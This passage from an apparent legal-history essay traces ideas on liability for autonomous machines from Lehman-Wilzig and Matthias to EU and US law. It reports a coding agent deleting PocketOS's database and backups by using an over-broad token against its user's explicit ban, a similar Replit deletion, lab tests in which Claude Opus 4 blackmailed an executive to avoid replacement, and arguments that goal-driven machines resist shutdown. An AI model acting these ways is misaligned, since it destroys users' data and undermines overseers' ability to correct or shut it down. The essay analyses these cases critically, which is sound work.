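Bertolini rejected the comparison with animals. A dog that chases a cat and trips its owner is following its instincts against its training, whereas a self-driving car that crashes has misjudged something while doing the job its makers designed it for. Bertolini distinguished strong autonomy, which requires self-awareness and goals of one's own, from weak autonomy, the ability to work unsupervised towards a goal that a human has set. Only strong autonomy would force courts to stop treating robots as products. Lawmakers might still make the owner of a self-driving car pay first and insure against the cost, but they could do so for convenience,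 without deciding what the car is.

That last point seriously weakens Lehman-Wilzig's claim, because it separates the rule about who pays from the theory about what the machine is. Bertolini is less convincing on learning. He argued that a robot trained by trial and error should, like a guide dog, finish its training before anyone sells it, and that its maker therefore keeps control. This argument holds only if the robot stops changing once it is sold.

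Agency is also an awkward end point. Lehman-Wilzig called it "tailor-made" for the humanoid because the common law requires so little of an agent, who may be a slave, a child or insane and does not even have to accept the role. If so, agency is hardly a higher status than the ones before it, and a court could apply it to a robot without deciding that the robot has a mind. Bertolini objected that a machine cannot be an agent because it is not a legal person. The authorities Lehman-Wilzig cited partly answer this objection, though they were about human beings.

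By 2007 Lehman-Wilzig had moved the decisive step, or "Rubicon", to the point where a being acquires volition, which he placed between animals and the categories above them. He also pointed out that children in medieval Europe had been treated more or less as little adults and later gained protection by losing legal independence, so legal status does not always rise. He still expected society to give artificial beings more rights over time, but he wanted lawmakers to go slowly and let custom lead. His new worry was that if rights depend on ability, a being that surpasses humans could argue that it deserves more rights than they do.

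### Frankenstein in later legal writing

Wein opened his 1992 article with Frankenstein and described the law as a tool people use to try to tame the "monster". He seems to have had the films in mind, since his creature is made of flesh and wire electrodes and its maker is a maniac. His examples of harm are much more ordinary. In one, a man named Stagg deposited $608 at a cash machine on 4 January, but the machine printed 4 March on the slip. When his account went overdrawn, he told the bank about the error. People at the bank believed their records over their customer, and a week later the bank accused him of theft. He spent two days in jail before the slip turned up. He settled for $50,000, of which the bank's president and vice-president together paid $20,000.

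Wein also described a harder case, in which nobody makes a mistake. A neural network, a program that learns from examples, had detected 97.2% of heart attacks among emergency patients, while doctors detected 77.7%. A hospital that relied on it would save lives overall, but the program might still miss a heart attack that a doctor would have caught. Wein thought the programmers might not have been negligent in such a case even if the program's decision was, so people should be able to sue the machine. Bertolini replies to such proposals that a robot with no income can pay only with money somebody else has given it.

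In February 2017 the European Parliament used the same story in a resolution that asked the European Commission to propose civil law rules for robots. The first clause of its introduction mentions Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion, the Golem of Prague and Karel Čapek's robots. Members passed the resolution by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions. SCL's *A Call to Regulate Frankenstein* (2017), a comment in the legal press, questioned whether the nineteenth century or the twenty-first had inspired the legislators. The resolution also asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" in the long run, so that they could be responsible for damage they cause. The Commission did not mention this idea when it announced its approach to AI in April 2018.

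## The forecast beside later thinking and events

In December 2006, ten years before the European Parliament raised the idea of electronic persons, Lehman-Wilzig suggested a slower route to rights for machines at a colloquium in Florida. The colloquium was about "transbemans", the organisers' word for beings, such as conscious computers, that might claim human rights without being legally human. His short talk, published in 2007, relies on the 1981 article, and he had copies of it ready for the audience.

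Lehman-Wilzig told his listeners that the article was mainly about the "legal culpability" of beings that people do not consider fully human. He had put Frankenstein in the title because he was writing about robots that become autonomous and cause harm. He did not mention Aldiss's novel. In the talk, he turned to the rights of such beings, which he called the other side of the coin.

Lehman-Wilzig admitted that volition, his new dividing line, was hard to define. An animal that fights off a predator makes a choice of some kind, but people call it instinct. He then asked how much human behaviour is free of instinct, reflex or upbringing. He did not answer, so it is unclear how a court could tell when a machine had volition.

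Lehman-Wilzig's distinction between servants and agents is easier to apply, because anyone can read an instruction and see how much it leaves open. He thought computers directing traffic or trading shares in 2006 already worked without continual instructions. He expected machines to move from servants to agents as they made more decisions for themselves.

He also had a new idea about how to avoid a revolt. Humans had demanded rights for great apes, which Spanish legislators were then considering. Lehman-Wilzig argued that if people campaigned for robots in the same way, robots would not need a "Spartacus uprising". He warned that legislating from above before custom had prepared people would probably cause a backlash. But he was optimistic that custom would prepare them because people so readily see humanity in machines, and he cited the craze for AIBO, Sony's robot dog.

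### Harm with nobody to blame

Andreas Matthias, of the University of Kassel in Germany, had already used the same toy as an example in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He imagined an AIBO that nobody had programmed to gallop. It experiments with its walk, finds that galloping saves its battery, and runs into a child.

His argument starts from the premise that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who had control, because it lists what the machine will do. An operator who follows the manual accepts responsibility for the results, and the manufacturer is responsible for anything the manual does not cover. For example, the person who lit a candle is to blame if it burns a house down, but the manufacturer is to blame if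 the candle explodes.

A machine that keeps learning after it is sold does not fit this arrangement. Matthias described an office tower whose lifts learn the building's traffic by trial and error. They leave an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the company loses a lot of money because the executive misses a meeting. The operator gave no bad command. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but cannot predict what a lift will do at a given moment. Better engineering cannot remove all the errors, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for cases like this, in which a machine causes harm that no human could foresee or control well enough to be fairly blamed. He thought society was unlikely to give up these machines.

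Matthias gives a fuller version of the argument from machine learning, which the checkers program already supported in 1960. The argument requires only that a machine's rules change after it leaves the factory, not that the machine have volition, life or a humanoid body.

The argument is weak where Matthias treats moral blame and legal liability as one thing, as he mostly does. A law can make the lift company pay compensation without finding it at fault. Matthias himself observed that taxes and insurance spread the cost of blameless accidents, and that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without advertising the danger. The responsibility gap is therefore much wider for blame than for compensation.

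### Goals and subgoals

A machine can also be dangerous because its makers gave it the wrong goal, even if it never changes its rules. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, used a chess robot as his example because it sounds harmless. In a conference talk he posted online, *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), he argued that such a robot would resist being turned off unless people designed it very carefully. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) explained that a robot can't play chess when it is switched off, so a robot whose goal is good chess should try to stay on.

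The same reasoning gives the robot other subgoals. It would seek more computing power, which would improve its chess, and resist being given a new goal, which would make it play less. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the point, arguing that almost any final goal, however trivial, gives a capable machine reason to protect itself, keep its goal unchanged and acquire resources, even if it has no hostility towards its makers.

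Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal means nothing outside the space of moves it searches. With more computing power, the program would search further among chess moves but still never consider its own power switch. This is right about ordinary chess programs, but it is less reassuring about a machine that can run commands on a computer, because such a machine can also act on passwords and shutdown settings.

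Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks the basic mistake is to give a machine a fixed goal and let it treat that goal as certainly correct. He and his colleagues analysed what happens if the machine is unsure. Suppose it is considering an action whose value to its owner is U, and it does not know U. If it acts, the expected value is E[U]. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it lets the owner decide, and the owner allows the action only when U is positive, the expected value is

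E[max(U, 0)]

which is never lower than either alternative. For example, let the action have a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of costing 20. Acting is then worth −2 on average, switching off is worth 0, and asking is worth 6. The result depends on an owner who judges correctly. It also depends on the machine's doubt, because a machine that is certain U is positive gains nothing by asking.

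### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company that makes booking software for rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, an AI agent deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single call to a cloud provider. An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser or a command line. This one was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

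The founder, Jer Crane, had the agent working in a staging environment, a copy of the system that engineers use for testing. The agent ran into a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it. It used an access token that was meant for a limited function but in practice gave broad powers over the company's cloud systems, as Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* explains. The deletion took nine seconds. Crane had told the agent not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless he explicitly asked for them, according to Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*.

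Rental companies temporarily lost access to their customer records and bookings. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, reports a 30-hour outage.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent produced a message that several headlines called a confession or an apology. It included the words "you never asked me to delete anything", quoted in Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026), and added that the agent should have asked first. The message is weak evidence about the cause, because the model generated it afterwards in answer to an unhappy user, and it need not describe the computation that led to the deletion. Crane thought the AI had misjudged its task and acted with too much autonomy, but without malice, according to IBTimes UK's *Startup Says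 AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems*.

A similar accident had happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was trying out an AI agent from Replit when the agent wiped a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that the data covered more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

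In Lehman-Wilzig's terms, the PocketOS system was closer to an agent than to a servant, because Crane gave it a task and let it choose the method. But Crane had also forbidden some methods, so a lawyer would say that the agent had exceeded its authority. The question of volition adds little here, because the system selected a command that its user had forbidden, and the customers lost their bookings, whether or not it had any volition.

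Matthias's account fits only in part. Nobody chose the deletion or could have predicted it that afternoon. But people could have foreseen that software with the power to delete everything might someday do so. Those who issued a token with that power and set up the backups so that one call could destroy them too had a good deal of control, and they fairly bear at least some of the blame.

Crane's instructions ruled out destructive commands, so the incident differs from the monkey's paw, where the wisher forgets to mention something he cares about. If a goal was misspecified, it was probably in the model's training, which may have rewarded finishing a task more strongly than respecting a restriction, but the reports of the incident can't confirm this guess. The system did not try to protect itself, though its use of a token intended for something else weakly resembles the resource-gathering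 that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. Russell's analysis fits best, since asking Crane would have taken only a few minutes and the system's wrong guess led to the loss of a database.

The agent was a program with no body, unlike the humanoids Lehman-Wilzig had in mind. It could choose its own methods, acted through permissions instead of machinery, and damaged records and businesses.

### Tests, escapes and misuse

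Laboratory tests provide some evidence that AI models act to protect themselves. In 2025 Anthropic placed 16 models from several developers in a fictional company and gave them access to its email. In one version, the model learned from the messages that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs. Instructions against such conduct made blackmail rarer but did not eliminate it.

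This closely resembles the reasoning of Omohundro's chess robot, although Anthropic had designed the story to leave the model few other ways to avoid replacement. Models may also behave differently when they treat a scenario as fiction. In a variant of the test, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in about 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real and about 7% of those where it wrote that it was being tested. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time.

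By late 2026, some politicians and campaigners were saying that tests themselves had led to real harm. In a press release from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs complained that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". In a September letter to the US Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations referred to a summer "wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and to models escaping human oversight. Neither document describes a particular incident, so they are better evidence of political alarm than of how the systems failed. If the descriptions are accurate, these cases are closer to the 1981 forecast than PocketOS is, because the systems got past barriers that people had built to hold them.

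Lehman-Wilzig asked what the law should do when an autonomous machine causes damage that nobody intended, or that only the machine intended. Hacking by people who use AI as a tool is a separate problem, because a criminal who orders a model to break into a network intends the damage.

### Has the law moved beyond products?

Lehman-Wilzig expected courts to move from product liability to the law on dangerous animals, and thought further steps would then be inevitable. European lawmakers have instead broadened what counts as a product. In 2024 the European Union replaced its 1985 product liability directive with one that explicitly covers software, including AI, and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers can be liable without being at fault, and courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after the sale when deciding whether it is defective. Matthias's lift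 company would therefore find it harder to escape liability by pointing out that its lifts had changed.

The new directive compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, but it excludes data used for professional purposes, so a company in PocketOS's position could not claim under it. The European Commission also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022. Like the new directive, it would have held people or companies liable, and it would have helped victims prove that somebody's fault had caused an AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

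Two American states have gone further and blocked the later steps. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, traces the first such law to Tammy Nichols, an Idaho legislator who warned her colleagues in 2022 about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Idaho's statute denies personhood to AI, animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects. Utah passed a similar one in 2024. Corporations remain legal persons in both states, which Liebman considers inconsistent, since under the leading theory of personhood anything with legal rights or duties is a person.

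These laws are the backlash that Lehman-Wilzig warned of in his talk, but they came earlier than he expected. He thought the backlash would follow an attempt to impose rights for machines through legislation, and neither state had granted AI any rights. Campaigns for animals and nature did much to provoke the laws. In 2006 he had seen the great apes as a precedent for robots. Legislators in Idaho and Utah evidently saw the same connection and denied legal personhood to both animals and AI.

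In Congress, the debate is about developers' liability. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported in October that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The SAFE AI Act, which Jacobs is sponsoring with Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, directly addresses Lehman-Wilzig's subject. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, the discussion draft that followed the November outline would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Like two rival bills, it would also create a regulator with the power to block dangerous models, but none of the three has become law.

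Like the old rule on goring oxen, the liability clause would not require the victim to show that anyone meant the harm. But it would make the developer pay, whereas the law on dangerous animals holds the keeper liable, and in the PocketOS case the keeper would be Crane. The clause also requires no theory of what the machine is. Bertolini suggested this sort of arrangement in 2013. The law still treats these systems as somebody's software, although engineers now call them agents.

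### How far the danger goes

Researchers disagree about whether accidents like the one at PocketOS are a passing problem of careless adoption or an early sign of something much worse. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They criticise AI executives for ignoring this constraint, and say some of the industry's strongest critics also ignore it when they treat slowing AI progress as the main way to keep people safe. Their priority is resilience, the ability of institutions to withstand harm.

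Kapoor and colleagues support this partly with experiments on long, open-ended tasks. In the first results, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" research papers produced by leading AI agents. Kapoor and colleagues contrast this with rapid progress on tasks whose results are easy to check, and plan to repeat the experiments as models improve. The results concern research ability, though, and an agent deleted a database without needing that ability.

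Narayanan and Kapoor had set out an earlier version of this view in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject both utopian and dystopian accounts that treat it as "akin to a separate species". Lehman-Wilzig's account of the humanoid belongs to the tradition they reject. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply on an internet forum, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and argues that superintelligent AI would bring changes too large for the comparison to hold.

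The September letter to the Senate represents the more alarmed side. Its signatories, who include the research group FAR.AI and the Future of Life Institute, write that the most advanced systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". ARI and the other groups argue that the risk is serious enough for government to set binding safety standards and require independent audits, though they do not predict that people will lose control. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, goes further. Prospect quotes him as saying that developers have caught AI systems lying and are "pretty sure" the systems "knew" that what they said was false.

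The PocketOS accident partly supports both sides. Narrower permissions and backups stored elsewhere would have prevented most of the damage, and these are the kind of resilience that Kapoor and colleagues recommend. But slow institutions did not protect PocketOS. Crane complained that the industry was connecting agents to live systems faster than it was building safeguards, and a small firm can connect an agent in an afternoon, long before laws or professional habits catch up. Better permissions will also protect people much less if more capable models can get around them, as Jacobs and the signatories believe some models already have with existing barriers.
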